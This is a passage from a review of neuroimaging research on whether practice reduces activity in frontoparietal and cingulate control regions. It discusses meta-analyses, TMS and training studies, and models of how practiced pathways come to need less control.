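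Parts of the left prefrontal cortex were active in both phases. During encoding, activity there nearly disappeared in the first practice run, but during response selection it was still visible in the last run. Van Raalten and colleagues take this as evidence against a general scaffold that people need less as they practice, and prefer the view that several resources contribute to different steps as needed. The timing does count against a scaffold that is withdrawn from both steps at once, but a domain-general region could produce the same result if it stopped helping with encoding while still helping with response selection.

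### The cingulate regions

The anterior cingulate was one of the most active regions when people first generated verbs, and Raichle and colleagues found that practice clearly reduced its activity. Later experiments don't consistently support this reduction.

van Raalten and colleagues also report falls in the anterior cingulate, immediately for encoding and from the fourth practice run for response selection. However, their table of encoding regions gives the name "anterior cingulate cortex" and the abbreviation "SMA", for supplementary motor area, to the same region. The peaks of activity in both phases were high on the inner wall of the frontal lobe, where the supplementary motor area lies. The falls may therefore belong mostly to a neighbor of the cingulate.

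Yeon and colleagues found no significant change in the anterior cingulate. They used a strict threshold and counted only fairly large clusters of activity, so they could have missed a small effect. But they did detect decreases in frontal and parietal activity with the same threshold.

Mohr and colleagues found that activity in the cingulo-opercular network rose during the 90 seconds of practice. This network includes the dorsal anterior cingulate, the middle part of the cingulate, the supplementary motor area, the anterior insula and part of the parietal lobe. Activity rose about as much in the control group, so the rise probably had more to do with time spent on a block than with learning the responses.

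Coupling between this network and the dorsal attention network, meaning how closely their activity rose and fell together, did grow more in the learners than in the controls. This was the largest practice-related increase between any two networks, and it came from many pairs of regions across them. Mohr and colleagues suggest that the stronger coupling let people turn what they saw into a response more directly. But coupling is a correlation, so it can't show whether one network was sending information to the other.

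The average increase in coupling also didn't predict which learners would speed up most. When the researchers tested all 154 connections between the two networks separately, one did, with a correlation of 0.47 that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. That connection joined the supplementary motor area to the precuneus, a parietal region on the inner wall of the brain, so this result is weak evidence about the anterior cingulate.

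Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In verb generation, a noun usually has several suitable verbs, which compete until people settle on one through practice. In the symbol task, people knew the right button from the beginning and had an error rate of only about 3% early in practice. If the anterior cingulate responds to conflict and errors, its activity should fall much more in verb generation. None of these experiments tested that explanation. Mohr and colleagues also averaged activity across 14 locations in the cingulo-opercular network, so an increase in the insula could have hidden a decrease in the cingulate. For now, the evidence that practice reduces activity is much stronger for lateral frontal and parietal regions than for the cingulate.

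### How fast activity falls and whether it follows performance

The drop in frontoparietal activity comes quickly. Mohr and colleagues found it within eight correct responses to each symbol, Yeon and colleagues between the first and second 30 trials, and van Raalten and colleagues within the first five-minute practice run for encoding. Shiffrin and Schneider's participants needed thousands of trials before their search became close to automatic, so much of the drop happens long before a task meets the usual behavioral tests of automaticity. Even after six practice runs, people in the letter-memory experiment showed no significant reduction in the extra time they needed for five letters compared with one. The early drop may reflect the end of a setup period in which people work out what the instructions require and memorize the rules.

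Some control activity lasts much longer. Schumacher, Hendricks and D'Esposito (2005), in *Sustained involvement of a frontal–parietal network for spatial response selection with practice*, scanned six people on three separate days. A circle lit up in one of four positions, and people pressed the button assigned to that position. The assignment never changed, but it was awkward. For the far-left position, for example, people used the right index finger. Each person did about 1,440 trials over the three days.

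The left dorsal prefrontal cortex was active only while the task was new. Premotor and parietal regions remained active, though less so with practice, and the right dorsal prefrontal cortex remained active throughout. People tend to respond on the same side as a stimulus, so participants may have needed some control to overcome that tendency even after hundreds of trials. The study had only six participants, so it is hard to know how general this pattern is, but it shows that a consistent mapping doesn't guarantee a rapid fall in activity in every frontal region.

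Performance often improves as activity drops. In the six-task experiment, people answered faster in the second block than in the first, by 220 ms for the first variant, 124 ms for the second and 74 ms for the third. The fall in frontoparietal activity also became smaller from the first variant to the third. People who sped up more in the first variant tended to have larger falls in activity, but Yeon and colleagues warn against relying on such correlations, which often need very large samples. In the maze experiment, people whose right premotor activity fell more made fewer stops as they practiced.

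But speed and brain activity don't always change together. The control group in the symbol experiment became 3.5% faster with no fall in frontoparietal activity, while the learners became 6.4% faster with a clear fall. Some of the improvement in speed must therefore have had another cause, perhaps getting used to the timing of the trials. In the letter-memory experiment, encoding activity fell two runs before people answered significantly faster. With only 11 people, the experiment could have missed a small gain in speed during those first two runs, but encoding activity had already fallen fully by then, with no comparable jump in speed.

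## Why do some training studies find no drop, or a rise?

Most of the experiments described so far scanned people during a single session of practice on one task, and frontoparietal activity usually fell. Results have varied more when training lasted days or weeks. Control regions became less active in some of these studies and more active in others, and in at least one study their activity changed just as much in people who hadn't trained.

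### What the meta-analyses found

Researchers usually combine these studies by location. They collect the coordinates of each study's peak changes, then test whether the peaks cluster more tightly than chance would predict. The resulting map shows where the studies agree.

Patel, Spreng and Turner (2013), in *Functional Brain Changes Following Cognitive and Motor Skills Training*, pooled 38 studies of healthy young adults who did the same task in the scanner before and after training. Activity fell in several control regions but rose in the default mode network and in the striatum, a set of deep brain structures that contribute to learning skills and habits. Agreement across the studies was fairly weak, since the largest cluster in the lateral prefrontal cortex came from only three of them.

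*What Is Targeted When We Train Working Memory?* (Vartanian, Replete and colleagues, 2022) covers only studies that both trained and tested working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it. The 32 studies had 813 healthy participants, with an average age under 65. Decreases clustered in frontal and parietal regions. Increases made up 176 of the 385 peaks in the original studies, but their locations varied too much to form a cluster.

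Li, Liu and Liu (2026, *Behavioral and Brain Functions*) combined 67 studies of many kinds of cognitive training in several age groups. Performance improved by about half a standard deviation (Hedges' g = 0.546, 95% confidence interval 0.414 to 0.678). Activity fell in the anterior cingulate on both sides and rose in the right superior parietal lobule, the upper part of the parietal cortex.

*Behavioral Improvement and Task-Related Brain Activation Following Cognitive Training* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covered 64 studies with 2,416 participants, who were children, adolescents or adults up to 35. Each study used structured cognitive training and reported either changes across the whole brain or no changes. After training, four regions were more active and three were less active.

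| Meta-analysis | Studies | Control regions that became less active | Control regions that became more active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 38 | Lateral prefrontal, superior parietal, dorsal anterior cingulate, right anterior insula | None |
| Vartanian and colleagues | 32 | Lateral and superior frontal, inferior parietal, medial frontal next to the cingulate | None |
| Li and colleagues | 67 | Anterior cingulate | Right superior parietal |
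| Fan and colleagues | 64 | Left anterior cingulate, right insula | Right superior parietal |

The last two rows probably aren't independent. The three people who wrote the 67-study analysis also worked on the 64-study one, and both analyses report the same behavioral effect size and confidence interval to three decimal places.

The rises in the 64-study analysis are also weaker than the falls, with peak scores of 1.06 to 1.52 compared with 1.89 to 2.93. Fan and colleagues didn't correct their main brain maps for the number of locations tested, and they describe the results as exploratory. Vartanian and colleagues did apply a correction, so the falls they report are better supported.

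The four analyses agree better about the cingulate than the single-session experiments did. Each found that activity fell in the anterior cingulate or the medial frontal cortex beside it. Some labels are doubtful, because Patel and colleagues place their "dorsal anterior cingulate" cluster in Brodmann area 6, which contains the supplementary motor area. But the cluster in the 64-study analysis peaks lower, within the cingulate region. Cingulate activity may well fall with longer training even if it changes little in the first few minutes.

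The superior parietal lobule is harder to explain, since it became less active in one set of studies and more active in another. Differences between cognitive and motor training can't fully account for this. Kelly and Garavan, in *Human Functional Neuroimaging of Brain Changes Associated with Practice* (2005), describe two studies of movement learning. In one, the region became more active as people learned to trace a shape, and in the other it became less active as people learned to coordinate their hands.

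### Tasks that vary or get harder

Frontoparietal activity didn't fall in Mohr and colleagues' control group, whose task had no fixed responses to learn. If that were a general rule, working-memory training shouldn't reduce activity much either. In the n-back task, for example, people watch a stream of items and report when one matches the item n steps earlier. The same item can be a match now and a non-match a few seconds later, so the mapping from item to response varies. Many training programs are also adaptive, increasing n as people improve.

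Activity often falls even when training is adaptive. Vartanian and colleagues found a decrease in the right middle frontal gyrus, part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. Five studies contributed to that result, and three of them gave at least some participants adaptive n-back training. Fan and colleagues found that young adults had lower activity in part of the right prefrontal cortex with adaptive training than with training at a fixed difficulty. One likely reason is that the scanner task doesn't get harder as the training does. Someone who has worked up to 5-back at home will probably find 2-back easy in the scanner, even though they still can't answer by recalling fixed pairs.

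Schwarze, Laube and colleagues (2025) compared mixed practice with practice on one task at a time in *Intensive task-switching training and single-task training differentially affect behavioral and neural manifestations*. They assigned 187 children, aged 8 to 11, to three groups. Two groups played training games on a tablet for nine weeks, in 27 sessions of 30 to 40 minutes. Both groups' games had the same pictures and rules, but one group did 83% of its trials in blocks that mixed several tasks, while the other did 83% in blocks with a single task. The third group didn't train.

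Children in the scanner judged the age of a face, the type of a scene or the color of an object, depending on which shape they saw. Before training, the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active when these tasks were mixed than when the children did one at a time. After three weeks, that difference had shrunk in both training groups. By the end, only the group that practiced switching showed a larger drop in overall activity there than the untrained children did.

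This result seems backwards if steady repetition reduces control. But the rules for each task were consistent in both groups, so the children who switched could also learn them. They also had more practice choosing between the rules, which most of the scanner task required. That extra practice can't be the whole explanation, because their prefrontal activity also fell on single-task trials, which the other group had practiced far more.

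The difference between the two kinds of training is also uncertain. The estimated change relative to the untrained children was -1.48 for the switching group (95% interval -2.50 to -0.31) and -0.54 for the single-task group (-1.66 to 0.53), so the intervals overlap considerably. Only 23 and 24 children in these groups had usable scans at the end.

### Hours of training and the timing of the scan

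An early review that Vartanian and colleagues discuss suggested that results conflict because the studies differed in length of training. Studies with less than three hours of training had found decreases in activity, while those with more had found both decreases and increases. The proposed explanation was that people quickly learn strategies and get used to the material, which lowers activity, while their memory capacity grows more slowly, which raises it.

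Some evidence fits this explanation. *Review of the Neural Processes of Working Memory Training* (2020) describes an experiment by Garavan and colleagues in which brief training lowered frontoparietal and cingulate activity. Fan and colleagues also found that, in young adults, more training sessions were associated with higher activity in a medial frontal region that overlapped the area where cingulate activity decreased.

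But long training can lower activity too. The working-memory meta-analysis found a fall in left inferior parietal activity based on six studies, which gave people between one and 20 sessions. The longest program came to about 13 hours. Hours of training are therefore a poor predictor of whether activity rises or falls in any one study.

The delay between practice and the scan can also matter. Kelly and Garavan describe an experiment by Shadmehr and Holcomb in which people learned to reach for targets while a robotic arm pushed their hand off course. Activity shifted from frontal regions to the parietal cortex and cerebellum, but only when people returned 5.5 hours after practice, even though their reaching had not improved further. A scan straight after practice would have missed the shift.

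### The stage of the task

A working-memory trial has several stages, and practice may affect only some of them. In *Regional specificity and practice*, Landau, Garavan and colleagues (2007) measured brain activity separately at each stage as people remembered objects or locations. Over a single session, activity fell when people took in the items and when they answered, but not while they held the items in mind. van Raalten and colleagues also found that encoding and response selection changed at different times. A researcher who measures only the delay could therefore miss a drop that occurred during encoding and response.

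The result also depends on whether people practiced the task they do in the scanner. Fan and colleagues found that, after training, medial frontal activity was higher when the scanner task was new than when it was the trained one. We would expect this if much of the drop in activity depends on knowing a particular task.

Some of the drop in activity may carry over to untrained tasks, though. Miró-Padilla, Bueichekú and Ávila (2020), in *Locating neural transfer effects of n-back training on the central executive*, trained people on the n-back for a week and scanned them during a different test, in which they kept adding the last two numbers they had heard. Activity in the front part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex fell and was still lower five weeks later, although they hadn't improved at the addition test.

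### Control groups

Without an untrained group, researchers can't tell the effect of training from the effect of being scanned again. *The Effects of Working Memory Training on Brain Activity* reports an experiment with 46 healthy volunteers, half of whom did ten sessions of adaptive n-back training over two weeks. Everyone did an easy 2-back task in the scanner before, halfway through and after the two weeks. Both groups improved at the task, and frontal and parietal activity changed between scans, but the pattern of change didn't depend on whether people had trained.

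This doesn't mean that practice had no effect, because the untrained group had also practiced the task three times in the scanner. In single-session experiments, much of the drop comes within a few minutes. If the same happens with the 2-back, most of the drop in both groups would have come from the scans alone, and the ten sessions at home would have added little.

The parietal results in the task-switching experiment show the same problem. In the right superior parietal lobule, the extra activity for mixed blocks shrank in the children who trained, but the change wasn't reliably different from the change in untrained children. Without an untrained group, Schwarze and colleagues might have attributed the decrease to nine weeks of practice.

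The meta-analyses only partly solve this. Vartanian and colleagues used the comparison with a control group when a study reported one, and otherwise the change from before to after training. The decreases they found are therefore likely to include some effect of repeated testing.

### Age and health

Vartanian and colleagues left out studies of older people because older adults often activate more of the brain than younger adults on the same task, probably to compensate for cognitive decline. They suggest this exclusion may be one reason they found only decreases, while earlier meta-analyses found both increases and decreases. But they also note that training has both raised and lowered activity in older people.

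Among children and adolescents, Fan and colleagues found increases in activity in the right middle frontal gyrus and right inferior parietal cortex that didn't appear in young adults. Activity also fell near the left middle frontal gyrus, so their pattern isn't simply the reverse of the adult one. The researchers mapped each age group separately and didn't test whether the maps differed, and only 20 of the 64 studies included children or adolescents.

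The clearest rises are in people with illnesses. *Cognitive training in neurological disorders* (2026) pooled 21 studies of patients and found only increases relative to controls, in the precuneus and the left precentral gyrus, which is mostly involved in movement. *Neural Correlates of Cognitive Gains Induced by Commercially Available Cognitive Training Programs* (2026) found that activity rose in the left anterior cingulate, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. The result was much the same when the researchers excluded studies that included cognitively unimpaired people. A damaged or poorly functioning region may have to become more active before a patient can do the task well, so these rises are weak evidence of how healthy people acquire a skill.

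### The same regions or different ones

Kelly and Garavan distinguish two ways in which activity can rise in some places and fall in others. In redistribution, people keep using the same mental operations and broadly the same regions, but activity falls in control regions and rises in task-specific ones. In reorganization, people switch to different operations, so the active regions change too. Someone who gets faster at counting from F to O would, if anything, show redistribution, while someone who stops counting and remembers the answer might show reorganization.

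One of their examples of redistribution is an experiment by Sakai and colleagues in which people learned the correct order for pressing pairs of buttons. Activity moved from the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and pre-supplementary motor area to the precuneus and the intraparietal sulcus. Prefrontal activity fell sooner in people who learned well. The intraparietal sulcus belongs to the frontoparietal control network, so activity can rise in one part of that network and fall in another while someone learns a single task. This could explain some of the parietal increases in the meta-analyses, although we can't confirm it from coordinates alone.

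The two patterns are often hard to tell apart. A region that no longer appears on the activation map after practice may have stopped contributing, or its activity may have fallen just below the statistical threshold. Kelly and Garavan therefore recommend checking whether people are still using the same mental operations, which requires behavioral evidence as well as scans. Two groups could do the same training and show opposite changes because one rehearsed the items faster and the other found a way to group them.

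### Recordings from monkeys

In *Changes in Prefrontal Neuronal Activity after Learning to Perform a Spatial Working Memory Task*, Qi, Meyer and colleagues (2011) recorded from individual neurons in monkeys before and after training. Once the monkeys had learned the task, more prefrontal neurons responded, and activity was higher while the monkeys held information in mind. This looks like the opposite of the human result.

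But the monkeys and the people started from different points. Before training, the monkeys only had to keep their eyes still while the stimuli appeared, so they had no reason to remember anything. A person can follow spoken instructions and do a working-memory task on the first trial. The monkey recordings therefore compare doing the task with not doing it, whereas human practice studies compare skilled performance with first attempts. Prefrontal activity could easily rise as an animal learns what to do and fall later as the task becomes routine.

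The methods also measure different things. Each point in an fMRI image combines the effects of a very large number of neurons, so some could fire more after training even if the total signal fell. Vartanian and colleagues warn that fMRI can't identify the cellular changes behind a rise or a fall.

### When a drop is likely

Frontoparietal activity falls most reliably when healthy people practice a task with fixed responses and are scanned on the same task and material from the first few trials onward. Working-memory training often reduces this activity too, even though the responses vary, when the task in the scanner stays equally difficult, but repeated scanning may account for much of that fall. Whether activity rises or falls is much less predictable when people train on one task and do another in the scanner, or when the trainees are patients. In all these cases, a scan that misses the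 first minutes of practice may miss most of the drop.

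## Does lower activity mean that control has withdrawn or that it works more efficiently?

A control region could become less active with practice for at least four reasons. Control may have withdrawn, meaning that the region contributes less because people now reach the answer another way. The region may do the same work more efficiently, or do it for less time on each trial. It may also respond less to familiar symbols and movements, which is called habituation.

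All four explanations predict a smaller signal, so comparing scans from before and after practice can't distinguish between them. Their predictions differ when researchers account for reaction time, or disturb the region and count people's mistakes.

| Explanation | Does the drop remain after correcting for reaction time? | Does disturbing the region still harm a practiced task? |
|---|---|---|
| The region contributes less | At least partly | Less than before practice |
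| Same work at lower cost | Yes | As much as before |
| Same work for less time | Mostly not | Yes, if the disturbance comes at the right moment |
| Habituation | Yes | As much as before, if the region still does the work |

Habituation would also lower frontoparietal activity whenever the material repeats, even if people have no fixed responses to learn. Mohr and colleagues' control group showed no such drop.

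### What "efficiency" explains

Researchers often describe a drop in activity as a gain in efficiency. In 2000, Garavan and colleagues found a drop after brief training and attributed it to practice, with no reorganization of the brain. Twenty years later, *Review of the Neural Processes of Working Memory Training* suggested that the same measurements may show improved neural efficiency.

Russell Poldrack, a psychologist who studies brain imaging, objects that "efficiency" only redescribes such a result. We already know that people did at least as well with less activity, and calling this efficient doesn't tell us what changed in the brain. Pernet (2014), in *Re-interpreting BOLD signal activation levels*, goes through the mechanisms that Poldrack considers when two groups or conditions differ in activity:

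- **Different mental processes.** A child with Tourette syndrome may be suppressing tics while doing the task, which a child without tics doesn't have to do.
- **A different neural computation for the same task.** One reader may pronounce a made-up word by converting letters to sounds, while a more skilled reader uses its resemblance to a real word.
- **The same computation at a lower intensity.** Neurons fire 10 times a second instead of 20, for the same length of time.
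- **The same computation for less time.** Neurons fire 20 times a second for 50 ms instead of 100 ms.
- **The same computation, intensity and duration, with a different energy cost.** Neurons might release less of the chemicals they use to signal, for example, or blood flow might respond differently to their activity.

Vartanian and colleagues accept Poldrack's criticism and use "efficiency" only for a difference in energy use. Showing such a difference would require information about metabolism inside cells, which fMRI doesn't provide. Their definition is stricter than ordinary usage, since most people would also call a region more efficient if it produced the same answer in half the time. Either definition works if researchers specify the mechanism they mean.

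*Neural Mechanisms of Willed Attention Control* defines efficiency as how accurately a computer could tell from brain activity where people had decided to attend, divided by the amount of activity. Both quantities are differences between two conditions. A region that carried more information with less activity would score higher. But the ratio doesn't measure energy use, and a computer may be able to read information from a region even if the rest of the brain doesn't use that information.

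### How a faster response can lower the signal

Suppose that before practice a prefrontal region takes 600 ms to choose a response, and after practice it takes 300 ms. Seeing the stimulus and pressing the button take another 300 ms and involve other regions, so reaction time falls from 900 to 600 ms. While the region is working, each of its neurons fires 20 times a second.

Before practice, each neuron fires 20 times per second for 0.6 seconds, or 12 times per trial. After practice, it fires at the same rate for 0.3 seconds, or 6 times. The fMRI signal changes over many seconds, so it mostly reflects the total number of spikes per trial. If it rose by 0.4% before practice, it will now rise by about 0.2%. The signal has halved even though reaction time has fallen by only a third. The region still does the same computation, and people still need it on every trial.

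If the neurons had instead fired only 10 times a second for 600 ms, they would also have fired six times. Yarkoni argues in *time-on-task effects in fMRI research* that people who see a larger response tend to assume a higher firing rate, although longer activity can produce the same pattern. Pernet suggests also recording the brain's electrical or magnetic activity, since those methods can follow changes too fast for fMRI.

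Reaction time is a particular problem for studies of control regions. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* found more frontal and parietal activity on slower trials across several kinds of task, including working memory and decision making. *Reading reshapes stimulus selectivity in the visual word form area* reports a similar correlation in the left inferior frontal gyrus, the insula and the intraparietal sulcus during a word-recognition task. In both analyses, activity varied with speed even among trials of the same kind.

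The same problem affects regions near the cingulate. *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* compared trials with and without conflicting information. After matching the trials for reaction time, the researchers found no difference in posterior medial frontal cortex activity. They warn that a larger sample might have revealed a small difference. Even so, some of the drop in medial frontal activity after practice could come from faster answers.

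One solution is to include reaction time in the statistical analysis. *Interpreting response time effects in functional imaging studies* (Taylor, Rastle and Davis, 2014) distinguishes engagement, which is whether a region represents the material at all, from effort, which is how hard it works on that material. If a difference in activity disappears after correcting for reaction time, both conditions probably engaged the region and one took more effort. If some of the difference remains, the region may be doing something extra in one condition. Taylor and colleagues had people read words aloud and found that some differences remained even where they had expected effort to explain everything.

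But correcting for reaction time can remove too much. Taylor and colleagues describe reaction time and brain activity as two measures of the same underlying processes, so neither causes the other. If practice lets people skip a slow comparison, they will answer sooner and the brain region that performed it will be less active. The correction would then hide a real withdrawal of control.

The choice of correction also matters. In Pernet's simulations, a model that treated activity as lasting for the whole reaction time worked well if the length of neural activity varied, but poorly if only its intensity did.

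Faster answers can't directly explain every drop in activity. In the letter-memory experiment by van Raalten and colleagues, activity fell during encoding, when people weren't responding. But they may have stopped studying the letters sooner, which would also shorten the activity.

### Stimulating the prefrontal and parietal cortex

A more direct test is to interfere with a region and measure how much performance drops. *fMRI Guided rTMS Evidence for Reduced Left Prefrontal Involvement after Task Practice* (Jansma, van Raalten and colleagues, 2013) used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil on the head produces brief magnetic pulses that induce currents in the cortex below. Researchers think that a rapid series of pulses makes a region less effective by adding noise to its processing.

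Nineteen adults memorized a set of five consonants, then saw ten letters one at a time and pressed one button for letters in the set (targets) and another for the rest. Before each session, they practiced with one fixed set for about 25 minutes, or 500 trials. During the session, some blocks used that set, and each of the others used a novel set of different consonants.

The first session took place in an fMRI scanner. For each person, the researchers found the points in the left prefrontal and left parietal cortex where activity rose most for novel sets, compared with a task of pressing buttons in response to arrows. Activity at both points was significantly lower for the practiced set (t = 5.53 for prefrontal and 5.42 for parietal, both p < 0.001). Choosing the points with the highest activity in the novel condition probably exaggerates the drop, because those peaks may be partly due to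 chance. But activity also fell in frontal and parietal areas across the whole group.

Each person then had two TMS sessions, one for each point. The coil gave five pulses, 100 ms apart, starting 50 ms after each letter appeared. People also did the task with a sham coil, which controlled for the sound and feel of the stimulation. The researchers measured harm as the difference in performance between real and sham stimulation.

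| Site | Did TMS lower accuracy on targets? | Was the harm smaller for practiced sets? |
|---|---|---|
| Left prefrontal | Yes, F(1,18) = 16.13, p = 0.001 | Yes, F(1,18) = 9.04, p = 0.008 |
| Left parietal | Yes, F(1,18) = 9.40, p = 0.01 | No, F(1,18) = 0.21, p = 0.65 |

Stimulation had no detectable effect on reaction times or on accuracy for letters outside the set. Jansma and colleagues suggest that prefrontal TMS briefly disrupted access to the memorized letters. Someone who can't recall that K was in the set will wrongly reject it but still correctly reject a letter that wasn't. If TMS had disrupted attention or the button press, people should have made more mistakes on both kinds of letter.

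After practice, people may no longer need to check the set because they have learned to press left when they see K. This fits Logan's idea that people shift from working out an answer to remembering it. It also fits withdrawal of control, since disrupting the prefrontal site with TMS affected performance less after practice. If the region had done exactly the same work more efficiently, TMS should have impaired performance about as much as before.

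Activity had also fallen at the parietal site, but TMS there impaired practiced and novel performance about equally. The parietal cortex may therefore have contributed just as much after practice while producing a smaller signal. Without the TMS results, the drops in activity at the two sites would have looked like evidence for the same change.

The evidence that parietal involvement stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that prefrontal involvement fell. Parietal TMS had a fairly small effect in both conditions, so a difference between them would be hard to detect. The parietal stimulation points were also widely scattered, so the researchers may have stimulated areas with different functions in different people. The right parietal cortex was also active and may have compensated for the disruption on the left. Jansma and colleagues analyzed the two sites separately and did not directly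 test whether practice changed the effect of TMS more at one than at the other.

The prefrontal result has other possible explanations. People could tell real from sham stimulation, although expectation should probably have changed reaction times or responses to non-targets as well. Practice also improved accuracy, so the same disturbance might have caused fewer mistakes because people knew the letters better. We would then expect parietal TMS to do less harm after practice too, but its effect may have been too small for a reduction to show.

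TMS could also impair performance less after practice if the prefrontal region still did the whole job, only faster. The pulses came between 50 and 450 ms after each letter. If the region worked from 100 to 500 ms before practice and from 100 to 300 ms afterwards, four pulses would have arrived while it was working before practice, but only two afterwards. The experiment is good evidence against unchanged prefrontal processing that uses less energy, but it doesn't fully separate withdrawal from faster processing.

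### Different changes in different regions

Schumacher and colleagues also found more than one pattern in a single task. Left dorsal prefrontal activity disappeared after the first day, but activity on the right persisted. They think the left side helped people learn and organize the task, while the right side helped them choose each response. In their earlier work, activity on the right had risen as choosing a response became harder. People who were still slow on the third day tended to have more activity on the left (r = 0.73), as we would expect if they were still relying on a beginner's method.

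This evidence is weak because the study had only six participants. The drop was larger on the left than on the right, but the difference (t(5) = 2.12) is significant at the 5% level only in a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in just one direction. The researchers also acknowledge that the decline in premotor and parietal activity could reflect either habituation or greater efficiency. They didn't disrupt any of the regions, so we can't tell whether participants still needed the regions that stayed active.

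### Faster processing after two weeks of practice

Dux, Tombu and colleagues concluded in *Training improves multitasking performance by increasing the speed of information processing* (2009) that practice doesn't reduce the prefrontal cortex's role. Seven people trained daily for two weeks on two tasks, according to Medical Xpress' *Multitasking ability can be improved through training* (2009). They pressed buttons in response to faces and spoke syllables in response to sounds, sometimes separately and sometimes together. The researchers scanned their brains three times.

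At first, people were much slower when they did both tasks together. By the second week, this slowdown had shrunk to about a tenth of its original size. The inferior frontal junction, a region towards the back of the lateral prefrontal cortex, was initially more active for two tasks than for one, but this difference shrank along with the slowdown.

*Integrating the Behavioral and Neural Dynamics of Response Selection*, by Buss, Wifall and colleagues, describes in detail three explanations that Dux and colleagues compared. If processing had moved out of the prefrontal cortex, activity in sensory and motor areas should have risen, but it didn't. If the two tasks had come to use separate groups of prefrontal neurons, they should have become easier for a computer to tell apart from the pattern of activity, but they became harder.

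The timing of the signal fitted a third explanation, that the same region had become faster. Early in training, activity peaked about 500 ms later when people did two tasks than when they did one. By the end of training, neither the timing nor the duration of the activity differed between the two conditions. The region may still have handled one task at a time, but quickly enough that the second was hardly delayed.

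This is direct evidence of faster processing, but the evidence against the other explanations is much weaker. *How brain training makes multitasking easier* (Buchen, 2009) reports that Poldrack found the timing result interesting but was wary of relying on the failure to find rerouting, since other analyses might have detected it. That concern is reasonable with seven participants. *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* summarizes later research that has also linked multitasking training to less overlap between tasks' activity patterns.

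Buss and colleagues used a computer model to propose how the region might become faster. In the model, each task has an attention unit, and the two units inhibit each other. When both tasks arrive together, this competition delays them. Each time the model makes a response, a simple learning rule raises the resting activity of the units involved, so they start closer to the threshold for responding and reach it sooner. With practice, the competition takes less time, but every part of the model is still used.

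The model reproduced the improvement in dual-task reaction times with an average error of about 16 ms. The error rose to 43 ms when only the attention system could learn, and to 161 ms when only the connections between stimuli and responses could. The model's gain in speed therefore depended on both kinds of learning. Buss and colleagues had set the model's parameters to match people's behavior in the first session, so the good fit shows that this mechanism could work, but not that the brain uses it. Poldrack's objection doesn't apply to this model, because "efficiency" here refers to a specific change that researchers can look for.

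The memory and dual-task experiments may concern nearby parts of the brain. In the scans by Jansma and colleagues, the largest drop in frontal activity was centered on the left precentral gyrus, close to the usual location of the inferior frontal junction. Dux and colleagues didn't disturb that region, so their results can't show that people still needed it after training. Applying single TMS pulses at different times after each stimulus, before and after training, could help settle the question. If the region simply works faster, pulses should impair performance most at an earlier point after training than before it. If control has withdrawn, pulses should impair performance less at every point.

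## Why does a practiced task get its own pathway?

If control regions contribute less to a practiced task, something else must contribute more, most likely connections that lead from a particular stimulus or movement to a particular response. Such a pathway takes a lot of practice to build and is of little use for other tasks, but it can leave shared regions free for them.

### Visual and motor networks separate

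In *Learning-Induced Autonomy of Sensorimotor Systems*, Bassett, Yang and colleagues (2014) followed 20 people for six weeks as they learned sequences of ten finger presses. In each home session, people practiced two of the sequences 75 times, two 10 times and two only once. They also played all six in an fMRI scanner at the start and roughly every two weeks after that.

For each two-to-three-minute block in the scanner, the researchers sorted 112 brain regions into groups whose activity rose and fell together. Pairs of visual regions were in the same group 80% of the time, and pairs of motor regions 65% of the time. Pairs of the remaining regions, which include most of the frontal and cingulate cortex, were in the same group only 29% of the time.

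As people practiced, visual and motor regions shared a group less and less often, although the regions within each set stayed grouped with each other about as often as before. Bassett and colleagues point out that beginners depend on a visual cue for every key press. Someone who has learned the sequences only has to see which sequence to play, so the motor regions depend much less on input from visual regions.

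The remaining regions also grouped together less often with practice, and people who showed more of this change learned faster (r = 0.59, p = 0.006). The separation of visual and motor regions correlated less strongly with learning rate (r = 0.42, p = 0.065). With only 20 people, the difference between the two correlations is too small to show that only one of the changes matters for learning.

When the researchers tested each connection between the remaining regions, 180 connections predicted learning rate. Most of the regions with many such connections were in the frontal and cingulate cortex, and the researchers concluded that releasing these control hubs helps people learn. But they didn't correct for the number of tests. About 90 regions lie outside the visual and motor groups, which makes about 4,000 possible connections, so around 200 could pass a 5% threshold by chance.

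The better evidence is that the 180 connections were concentrated in a few regions, far more than in a random network (p = 0.00009). But noise in one region's signal affects all of its connections, which could also produce some concentration. And a region that is less synchronized with others may still contribute to the task.

In *Cortical changes during the learning of sequences of simultaneous finger presses*, Garzón, Helms and colleagues (2023) looked more directly at how the brain represents a trained skill. For six weeks, 33 people practiced sequences of piano-like chords with their left hand, while 30 others did not practice at home. Activity in the parietal and premotor cortex fell for trained sequences compared with untrained ones. Everyone played to a fixed beat in the scanner, so faster playing can't explain the drop.

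In secondary motor areas, which help select and plan movements, the activity patterns for trained and untrained sequences also became less alike, but the patterns for different trained sequences didn't reliably become more distinct from each other. Practice therefore seems to have changed how these areas handle trained sequences in general.

### How practice strengthens a pathway

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland's 1990 model of the Stroop task shows how a pathway could come to need less control. The model is a small neural network with one pathway from the ink color to the spoken response and another from the written word to the same response. Extra units represent the current task, naming the ink color or reading the word, and send supporting input to the matching pathway. The network gets much more training in reading than in color naming, so the connections in its reading pathway become stronger.

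The support matters because of how the units respond to input. If a unit's total input is x, its activity is

1/(1 + e^(-x))

This curve is nearly flat when x is very low and steepest when x is 0. Suppose a unit in the middle of a pathway has a resting input of -4, support from the task units adds 4, and a stimulus adds the pathway's strength. In a pathway of strength 1, a stimulus without support moves x from -4 to -3, and activity rises from 0.02 to 0.05. With support, the same stimulus moves x from 0 to 1, and activity rises from 0.50 to 0.73. The table shows the rise for three strengths.

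| Strength of pathway | Rise without support | Rise with support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

In this example, a well-practiced pathway without support responds slightly more than an unpracticed pathway with it. This is why people can't help reading the word when they are trying to name the ink's color. The practiced pathway still responds better with support, which fits Hoffman and Nelson's evidence that even automatic detection uses some attention.

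The model also implies that interference depends on how much practice each task has had compared with the other. MacLeod and Dunbar had tested this in 1988 by teaching people to call unfamiliar shapes by color names. At first, the color of a shape interfered with naming the shape, but not the other way round. After 20 sessions, the shapes interfered with naming the colors.

Both pathways exist in the model from the start, and practice only changes their strength. Other theories address how the brain acquires a direct pathway.

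### Learning a direct route from a slower one

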